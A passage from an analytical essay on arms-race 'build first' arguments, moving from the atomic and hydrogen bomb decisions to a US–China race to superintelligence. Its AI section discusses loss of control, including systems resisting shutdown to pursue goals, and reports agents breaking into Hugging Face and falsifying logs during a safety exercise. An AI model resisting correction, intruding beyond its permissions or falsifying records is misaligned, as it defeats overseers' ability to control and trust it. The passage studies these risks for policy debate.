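None of this shows that finishing the bomb was wrong. People often begin something for one reason and rightly continue for another, and a defender of the Manhattan Project can say that the war with Japan was reason enough to continue. Japan had not surrendered, though American bombers had killed about 90,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid in March 1945. American casualties on Iwo Jima and Okinawa had been heavy. Allied military leaders believed that only an invasion would force an unconditional surrender, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945). If the bomb could prevent an invasion, it would save many lives, including Japanese ones, and it would hardly matter that the project had begun with Einstein's fear of a German bomb in 1939.

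This is a serious defence, and it doesn't depend on anyone having been right about Germany. But it differs from the build-first argument and has to meet different conditions. Nobody in Washington thought that Japan was close to a bomb, and Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese one. The project was therefore no longer denying anyone a weapon, but providing a better way to win a war that the United States was already winning, which Pfaff's disadvantage test excludes. Under the more permissive formula from the *Hostages* case, which counts savings of time, life and money, the project would qualify fairly easily.

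The new reason also ties developing the bomb much more closely to using it. A bomb could have deterred Germany without killing anyone, but to end the Pacific war it had to be dropped or at least credibly threatened. If dropping it on a city was wrong, much of the reason for finishing it disappears too. Franck's committee hoped a demonstration could replace an attack on a city, but the four senior scientists doubted that one would work.

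Whether the bomb was strictly necessary depends on what else might have ended the war. According to *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, the history on the Atomic Archive website, Stimson saw two ways to avoid an invasion: redefining the terms of surrender or using the bomb. There was also the blockade, and the Soviet Union was expected to enter the war. Historians still disagree about whether these alternatives would have been enough, and how soon. For assessing the build-first argument, it is enough that the bomb's necessity in 1945 was a separate question that needed its own answer. There may have been a sound reason for using the bomb, but the government did little to check it before relying on it.

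### Whether an Allied bomb would have deterred Hitler

The case for starting work on the bomb, by contrast, still looks good. In 1941 and 1942 the Allies were fighting a regime that nobody could trust with a monopoly on the weapon, and they had no reliable information about what its scientists were doing. A government facing this decision is unlikely to have much stronger evidence of a rival's programme. However, the case assumes that an Allied bomb would have helped if Germany had built one too.

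In his 1985 article, Rotblat called his earlier faith in deterrence a folly, because he thought Hitler's last order from his Berlin bunker would probably have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany afterwards. Some of Hitler's actions support this view. In March 1945, as the Allies advanced, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, bridges and railways, with little regard for how Germans would live without them. He had also kept fighting while conventional bombing destroyed one German city after another, so the threat of losing a few more might not have deterred him.

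On the other hand, Germany had large stocks of nerve gas, against which the Allies had no good defence, and never used it on the battlefield. Hitler's advisers told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had it too. Fear of retaliation was probably part of the reason, though gas would also have been awkward for an army that relied on horses. The evidence suggests that a threat might have restrained Hitler while he still hoped to win or survive, but would probably have failed once he had lost that hope. Such a threat would also have required the Allies to tell him about their bomb, which they went to great lengths to hide.

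An unreliable deterrent still has some value, because Hitler would have had even less reason to hold back if only he had atomic bombs. But it has less value than a reliable one, which raises the threshold for building in the simple model used earlier. In that model, building averted four-fifths of the harm from a rival's monopoly and was justified if the chance of a rival weapon was above 11%. If an Allied bomb would have averted only a fifth of the harm, the threshold rises to 33%. If the danger from the Allies' own weapon is also twice as great, it rises to 50%. Arthur Compton, who in 1942 thought that Germany might be a year ahead, could have justified building even at that threshold. Frisch and Peierls, who in 1940 thought a German bomb only conceivable, would have had a good argument for research but a doubtful one for factories.

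### What follows and what does not

The atomic bomb case therefore supports starting a weapons programme out of reasonable fear much better than it supports continuing one. By the end of 1943 the Allies had good reason to ask whether Germany was still a nuclear threat, and by the end of 1944 they had most of the evidence that it was not. A justification based on a threat ends when the threat does, but the factories, staff and budget remain. For example, Rotblat was able to leave within weeks of learning that the German threat had ended, but the project could continue without him.

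The case also shows that a government can use a weapon on an enemy who had nothing to do with the reason for building it. Between about 110,000 and 210,000 people had died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, though fear of Japanese scientists had played no part in the Allies' decision to build the bomb. Anyone making that decision in 1942 should have counted this possibility among the risks of being the only side with the weapon. Few did, perhaps because people naturally imagine a weapon being used only against those they fear. A defender may reply that the bombs saved more lives than they took. If so, the risk was smaller than it looks, but it was still a risk, and the people in those cities bore most of it.

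The atomic bomb case does not show a close race, because Germany never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Nor did the Allied bomb keep Germany from getting one, since the German army and Albert Speer gave up on a wartime bomb for their own reasons. At most, the Allied bomb was insurance against a German bomb, which can be worth having even though Germany never built one.

The reason for building the bomb also doesn't justify dropping it. The fear that justified the Manhattan Project in 1942 was that Germany would build the bomb first, and that fear has no bearing on whether bombing Hiroshima was justified.

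Sceptics about arms races can also overreach, since one false alarm does not show that rivals are usually not building the weapon. The Soviet Union was working on a bomb by 1943, and an American who dismissed that danger as another false alarm would have been wrong.

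## When building first makes the rival build

The Soviet danger was real, but the Allies had helped to create it. Joseph Stalin approved a small atomic programme in the middle of the war, after his spies reported on British and American work. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, also wrote to him to urge a Soviet bomb, because he had noticed that American journals no longer published research on fission. But Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, failed to heed their spies and started a full-scale programme only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which outlines the historian David Holloway's research.

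Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Soviet leaders saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against their country. On 20 August 1945 Stalin put Beria in charge of building a Soviet bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949.

Political scientists call this kind of situation a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe as a result, and they respond in kind, even if no state wants a war.

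The Allied project also gave the Soviet Union much of what it needed to build its own bomb quickly. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a collection of extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes the physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined the Soviet department for atomic espionage after the war. He found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

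Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, since the discovery of fission was public and he had good physicists. But without Hiroshima he might have kept it a minor project for years while he rebuilt the country. The Allies had started their bomb because of Germany, but the country that responded to it was the Soviet Union. Niels Bohr had warned Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 of a race with the Soviet Union, so the danger could be foreseen. A government that builds a weapon to keep up with one rival should also ask who else will want it once it exists.

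### A threat partly of one's own making

Someone who pleads necessity usually treats the threat as coming from outside. In a security dilemma, the state making the plea creates some of the threat itself, which can weaken the plea in two ways.

If the state has already provoked the rival, it should have to do more before it builds than one that has not. Article 25 similarly bars a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the situation.

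Or the state may provoke the rival into building by building first. This objection does not depend on anyone being at fault. If the rival builds only because the state does, the state's weapon cannot be necessary to meet the rival's. Two governments can also provoke each other at the same time. Each can truthfully say that it faces a rival programme and would prefer both to stop, even though its own programme is the other's main reason for continuing.

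The earlier simple threshold model held *p*, the chance that the rival gets the weapon, fixed. This example uses the same harms (100 if only the rival has the weapon, 20 if both states do, and 10 if only the deciding state does) and assumes that *p* is 15%.

| Choice | Chance that the rival gets the weapon | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 15% | 15 |
| Build, with no effect on the rival | 15% | 11.5 |
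| Build, and the rival responds | 60% | 16 |

Building looks better than not building if the rival does not respond, but slightly worse if it does. The break-even point is 50%, so the rival's response would change a government's decision only if the government believed that its programme would more than triple the chance of a rival weapon.

The rival's reaction can reverse the verdict only if *p* starts between 11% and 20%. Below 11%, the state should not build even if the rival does not react. Above 20%, it should build even if the rival is then certain to follow, because the harm from two armed states is 20 and the expected harm from not building is higher. The range is narrow because two armed states are fairly safe in the model. If the harm when both have the weapon were 50 instead of 20, the verdict could reverse anywhere between 17% and 50%. The security dilemma is therefore a stronger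 argument against building weapons that would remain very dangerous even when both sides had them.

Building could also lower *p*, if a rival saw that it was far behind and gave up. Defenders of a sprint sometimes hope for this, but they need a reason to think that this particular rival would give up rather than speed up. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem either. A secret programme can't deter a rival, and it avoids provoking one only while it stays secret. The Manhattan Project did not stay secret from the Soviet Union, the country most likely to respond.

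A government can't simply take *p* from its spies' reports. Those describe what the rival intends while it believes that nobody else is building. The government also needs to know what the rival would do if it learned of a new programme.

### Two games

Whether the rival would respond, and whether it would stop if offered the chance, depends on what it wants. Game theorists study such choices by giving each side a payoff for every combination of decisions, and two games fit the build-first argument particularly well. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to represent how advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence see their situation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligent AI would instead be a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes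 the other will.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Swapping the two highest payoffs gives an example of a trust dilemma. The order of the payoffs matters more than their size.

| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| A state builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
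| A state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building, whether or not the other does. If the other holds back, building gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the other builds, building gives it 2 instead of 0. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This result does not depend on fear, since each state would build even if it were certain that the other would not.

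In the trust dilemma, a state that is sure the other will hold back does best to hold back as well. It builds only because it fears being left behind. If it puts the chance that the other will build at *q*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) and building is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, so it should hold back if *q* is below one third. A fairly small suspicion is therefore enough to start a race that neither side wants. A state may even expect its rival to build simply because it thinks the rival is afraid of it.

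Verification therefore has a different role in each game. In a trust dilemma, it may be all the states need. Inspectors can make mistakes, as long as they are good enough to keep each side's estimate of *q* below a third.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by building even if it knows its rival is holding back, so verification helps only if the rival can respond to a violation. Suppose the payoffs come once a year for ten years. A state that keeps an agreement gets 3 a year, or 30 in all. One that breaks it gets 4 a year until the other side catches up and 2 a year after that, so it gains more by cheating only if its lead lasts more than five years. Monitoring that reveals a violation in the first year or two would therefore make keeping the agreement the better choice, provided the other side could catch up within the next few years.

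The threat of punishment works less well the more decisive the weapon is. If the cheating side could use a lead of a few months to disarm everyone else, the others could not punish it afterward, so inspectors would have to find the project before it produced a weapon.

A government that sees its rival building can't tell from this alone whether the rival wants a monopoly or would prefer mutual restraint, since either kind of rival would build if it expected the other side to. The government can learn more by offering restraint that both sides can check. A rival that wants mutual restraint has reason to accept, while one that wants a monopoly has reason to refuse or stall. The answer is informative only if a frightened but well-meaning rival could accept the terms.

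Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that prisoner's dilemma reasoning holds the other side's choice fixed. Governments watch each other for years, they argue, and racing makes an opponent more likely to race. This seems right for projects large enough for a rival to notice. The objection matters less if the rival has already decided to build regardless of what others do.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

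In January 1950, American leaders thought they faced such a rival. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August. York (1975) points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most atomic scientists had expected this to take four or five years from the end of the war, but nearly everyone in Washington reacted as if it were a great surprise. Several physicists and officials, including Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use a fission bomb to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen and might be a thousand times more powerful.

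The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers about the Super. On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, replied that no member would endorse making it a high priority. The committee still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It also supported other work on nuclear weapons, and in the same report asked for more tactical atomic weapons, studies of how to produce more fissile material, and work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

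Six of the eight members present wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They wrote that its danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that it might become a weapon of genocide. They answered the build-first argument by saying that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from having its own, and that if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had.

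This argument attacks premise 3, that a rival's monopoly would be catastrophic. A hydrogen bomb is not decisive against a country that can destroy the owner's cities without one. The argument is awkward for people who object to slaughtering civilians, because it relies on a threat to do that with smaller bombs. But their point about necessity holds even for someone who accepts nuclear deterrence. York reports that opponents of the Super reasoned first that the country did not need the weapon for its security, and then that it would be wrong to start developing it in those circumstances.

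The other two members present, Enrico Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build hydrogen bombs. According to the main report, some members thought the American commitment should depend on how the Soviet government responded. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the weapon is evil in any light, since a Soviet refusal would not make it less evil. As policy, though, Fermi and Rabi's proposal was better than the majority's, because it asked the Soviet Union for something in return.

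It was also easier to verify than most arms agreements. Fermi and Rabi thought that existing methods would probably detect any programme advanced enough to lead to a test, and according to the main report, nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without testing one. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, developed the idea in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He described an agreement to ban thermonuclear tests large enough for other countries to detect. It would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have allowed theoretical work to continue. The two sides would still have had to decide how to treat boosted bombs, which also involve fusion and which the committee wanted to test.

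No one presented this option to Truman. His formal advisers on the question were Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. They met him for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to the account Bundy quotes, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when they all nodded, he said there was no choice. He had already found the Joint Chiefs of Staff persuasive when they wrote that it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not prevent it.

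Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but the build-first argument also depends on how soon they would build one, what they could do with a lead, and whether they would accept a ban. Bundy thinks Truman was right on the evidence he had, but that his advisers had given him too crude a choice. Neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

### Whether the United States could have waited

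York, a physicist and Livermore's first director, used the test record to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen device, too heavy to be a practical weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
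| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design that aircraft could readily carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

The Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 was probably smaller than King, and its makers could not scale up its design indefinitely. People who thought Truman had acted just in time pointed to that test, which came less than ten months after Mike, but *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) notes that tests of corresponding designs were three years apart.

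York imagined two worlds in which the United States held back on the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union did not. In both, American scientists kept improving fission bombs, and the Soviet test of 1953 set off an American crash programme. In the version he thought most likely, the Soviet Union would have tested its first true hydrogen bomb only in 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans, because it would have had no Mike test to show that a much better design existed. In the worst version he found plausible, the Soviet test still came in November 1955, and the Americans tested their own bomb sometime between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have mattered little, because it usually takes years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons, and because in 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200.

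York's dates involve much guesswork. The Americans found their successful design in 1951 while working on a test that the Soviet atomic bomb had prompted, and nobody can be sure they would have found it as quickly in 1954 or 1955. York thinks better computers and experience with boosted bombs would have helped. He also knew things about the Soviet tests that Truman could not have known. But the committee's main point did not depend on those dates, and Truman could have checked it in 1950. If American atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet Union that had hydrogen bombs, being a year or two late was tolerable. Bundy accepts York's technical case but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to break through first. That explains Truman's decision better than it justifies it, because protecting a president politically could not make such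 a weapon necessary.

Mike may even have helped the Soviet Union. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990 that its fallout could have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression. They found that British scientists learned the key to the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The Soviets later claimed to have bungled their analysis of the American fallout, so the argument is better evidence that a test can reveal a design than that Mike did.

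### Whether Stalin would have stopped

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist whose ideas were behind the Soviet hydrogen bombs and who later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as either a clever feint or stupidity. Either way, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake at once. He therefore thought American academics had been unfair to Teller.

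Sakharov had no reason to flatter the Soviet leadership, and the record supports him, since he was already working on the bomb in 1948, before Truman's decision. If he was right, the Soviets were almost certain to build a hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, and the security dilemma is little help in understanding this decision. The majority's hope that the United States could limit war by setting an example would also have been mistaken.

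He and York can both be right, however. York assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint, and argued that the United States could tolerate the risk. In terms of the two games, his claim is that a state with a large stock of atomic bombs and good detectors gets close to 2, rather than 0, if it holds back alone for a while, because it can catch up. If so, even a small chance of mutual restraint could have made waiting worthwhile for a government that preferred such restraint to having a monopoly.

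Sakharov's remark is also weaker evidence against the Fermi–Rabi pledge than against a unilateral promise. A leader who wanted to exploit American weakness might still have kept an agreement if a test would have revealed the violation and prompted an American programme. Stalin might well have refused to sign, or signed and prepared in secret. But he died in March 1953, before either country had a usable hydrogen bomb, and York thought that Eisenhower and Khrushchev were more interested in limiting arms. York put the chance that delay would have led to an agreement at well below even, but still thought that chance was worth some risk.

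Sakharov wrote in his memoirs, in a passage reprinted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, that he and his colleagues had felt certain the work was indispensable. He described his position in the 1940s and 1950s as "practically a mirror image" of Teller's, with the countries swapped. Both men could sincerely argue for building first, so a scientist's sincerity is poor evidence that the weapon is necessary.

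### Duties that come with building

If building a weapon can provoke a rival, a state that is permitted to build it still has obligations about how it does so. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, base these obligations on *jus ante bellum*, a recent addition to the just-war tradition that concerns how states prepare for war. They think a state may develop weapons that use AI in targeting, because other states are doing so and it has to protect its population. But they argue that it must rigorously test each weapon and review its legality before deploying it. It must also minimise the likelihood that its development of the weapon creates a security dilemma, in which other states rush their own weapons into service without enough testing.

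According to Regan and Davidovic, a security dilemma is more likely when states believe that attack has the advantage over defence, so that they would gain by striking first, and when they cannot tell whether the other side's weapons are for attack or defence. To reduce these fears, they suggest that a state avoid boasting of a decisive advantage or announcing an arms race. They also suggest that it publicly commit to testing, agree on common definitions with other states, share information and perhaps eventually allow some inspection. They admit that sharing can help an adversary build better weapons, and that a state also has to seem strong enough to discourage attack.

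These duties are reasonable for ordinary weapons but difficult for the builder of a decisive one. The builder can hardly reassure others that the weapon gives it no overwhelming advantage, because that advantage is the reason for building it. Secrecy makes openness difficult before the weapon exists, and afterwards the rival has seen what it can do. Regan and Davidovic worry mainly about a rival who deploys too hastily, but a rival who tests a decisive weapon carefully is still dangerous. For such a weapon, the second duty should include offering the rival a verifiable way for both sides to stop.

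In October 1949, Strauss advised that the United States needed a "quantum jump" to stay ahead. Truman kept his announcement as modest as he could, saying only that work on all forms of atomic weapons would continue, but he made no offer alongside it. Even if he was entitled to start the programme, he could have proposed a test ban on the same day without slowing the theoretical work.

### The control plans of 1946

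The United States had made a much larger offer once before. In March 1946 a group led by Acheson and Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, proposed that an international authority control uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant run by a nation would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was peaceful. The group also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its own territory.

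Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then settle the details of control.

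Each side's proposal required the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have known how to make more even after destroying the ones they had. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed with no reliable way to discover whether Stalin's scientists were still working on a bomb, which they were. The United States also kept making bombs, and in July, soon after the talks began, it tested two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

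Better terms would probably not have succeeded. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority ten months earlier, and his government was unlikely to allow foreign inspectors into such a closed country. Katzke and Futerman note that verification has historically worked where a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and has no place in the ordinary economy. Atomic energy met these conditions poorly because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so the plan needed an international authority to own them. A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have met those conditions much better.

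The failure therefore doesn't show that the American offer was insincere. A state can have a duty to offer control, but not a duty to secure agreement, because the rival may refuse. It can offer terms that it would accept in the rival's position, and revise them when the rival objects. The American government was generous in what it offered to give up eventually, but much less willing to revise its plan. A draft by a chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, printed in the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), still called the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals sound, but criticised American negotiators for a take-it-or-leave-it attitude.

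By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb. On 24 October 1949, six days before Oppenheimer's committee advised against the Super, the six permanent members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved an interim report on their consultations, according to UN records. The Americans had made their offer when only they had the bomb, which gave Stalin reason to suspect that they wanted to keep their lead. An approach in 1944, before either country had a bomb, would have required less trust from him, though he might have refused that too.

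## The argument applied to advanced AI

The United States and China are still in something like the position of 1944 with superintelligence, since each has reason to fear that the other will build it and neither has done so yet. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) would only match capable humans. Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AGI could do AI research and so help build its successors.

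### The case for building it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons, and that the survival of the free world was at stake because China could still win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two further parts of his case. He feared that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely. He also thought a healthy lead would make the technology safer. The United States could use some of the lead to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers intend, and could then set up international safety rules from a position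 of strength.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in October 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win. But a government can want the best AI industry in the world without running a crash programme to build one decisive system, and Katzke and Futerman object only to the crash programme.

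Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the case for a race to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or probably will. These roughly match the first three premises of the build-first argument. They don't address whether an American superintelligence would remove the danger, whether a milder measure would, or whether the risks are proportionate. Supporters of a race add that delay would postpone benefits AGI might bring, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth, and that safety researchers need to study the most capable systems.

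### Where the parties stand in late 2026

Amodei has since asked the industry to slow down. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2024 as long as democracies have a large enough lead over China to slow down together and still stay ahead.

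President Trump refused to slow down, and said that whoever wins AI wins. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology. He granted that it had some bad elements that needed careful handling. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump also said that Americans had just invented "SI". His administration uses this abbreviation of "superintelligence" for AI in general, so he may not have meant a system that far exceeds humans.

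The two governments are at least talking. At their first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release because hackers could have exploited it. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

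Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the vaguer Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

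None of this limits what either country may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

### Whether the first builder would dominate

To dominate a nuclear power, the first state with superintelligence would have to neutralise its rival's ability to retaliate before the rival caught up. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the case for racing depends on a sudden leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up or see the danger early enough to interfere.

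Some analysts think advanced AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others think spies would soon remove any advantage. Rendall and his co-authors mention the view that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to rule the possibility out, but it doesn't justify confidence that the first builder would dominate.

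Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI progressed through numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier technologies that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a country with better designs would still need factories to make them.

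A large lead may also be hard to keep. A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, or steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level could stop a determined attack by a leading state.

An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could turn a lead of months into a very large gap in capability. This is the main reason to think that AI could be decisive where the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was not. Premise 3, that a rival's monopoly would be catastrophic, is therefore plausible if progress becomes explosive and much weaker if it does not. Nobody knows whether it will, and a government can reasonably worry about an intelligence explosion without treating it as established.

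### Whether China is racing

China could get superintelligence without racing for it, because its companies might reach it at an ordinary commercial pace. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, has pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

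There is much less evidence of a state-run sprint. Rendall and his co-authors write that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and they do not see the secrecy and controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies published many of their models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of them work for technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation, much as the armed forces that warned of a missile gap stood to get larger budgets.

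Those companies could still be right, and we cannot rule out a secret programme from China's public behaviour. Xi might be calling for safety because his government wants mutual restraint, or because it is behind and would gain if the leading country slowed down. It is safest to conclude that China is competing hard in AI, but that nobody has shown it is racing to build superintelligence.

The more dangerous a government's own system would be, the more evidence of a rival weapon the government needs before building. In the earlier threshold model, building made sense once the chance of a rival weapon passed 11%. That model set the harm at 20 if both states had the weapon, 10 if only the deciding state had it, and 100 if only the rival did. A weapon that might escape its builder's control would raise the first two figures. If they rose to 80 and 60, the threshold would be 75%.

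### Whether the builder would control it

Premise 4, that having the weapon would remove the danger, fails if the builder cannot control what it builds. Designers may give a system the wrong goal. Training also rewards what a system does and reveals little about why it does it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently once people rely on it. Many goals would be easier to achieve with more power and no risk of being switched off, so a superintelligence could resist its makers without being hostile to them.

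Existing systems already cause some trouble of this sort. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The incident is good evidence that developers do not fully control today's systems, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might be harder to control or might come with better methods of control.

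Expert opinion on the risk varies widely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes loss of control, and probably human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% thought there was at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers have no special ability to forecast such things, but those figures are high enough for the risk to weigh heavily in a judgment of proportionality, particularly because people in every other country would share it.

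Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is more dangerous if the assumptions behind it are true. A system that could defeat every army would be disastrous to lose control of. It would also probably have to improve very quickly to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to develop controls. So the better the evidence for premise 3, the weaker the case for premise 4 tends to be. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can still accept both premises, but a government would need good grounds for thinking so before it started.

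They also show how a government might take the risk anyway. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence, with human survival at stake, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build one, because 10% is less than 20%.

That answer depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and an American superintelligence would remove the Chinese danger entirely, not building carries a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Building is then the worse choice if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Many people would put the ratio much higher, since a dictatorship can fall but extinction is permanent. Arthur Compton, who wanted a faster bomb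 programme in 1942, reasoned similarly about the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. According to a 1959 magazine article, he said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

### War and concentrated power

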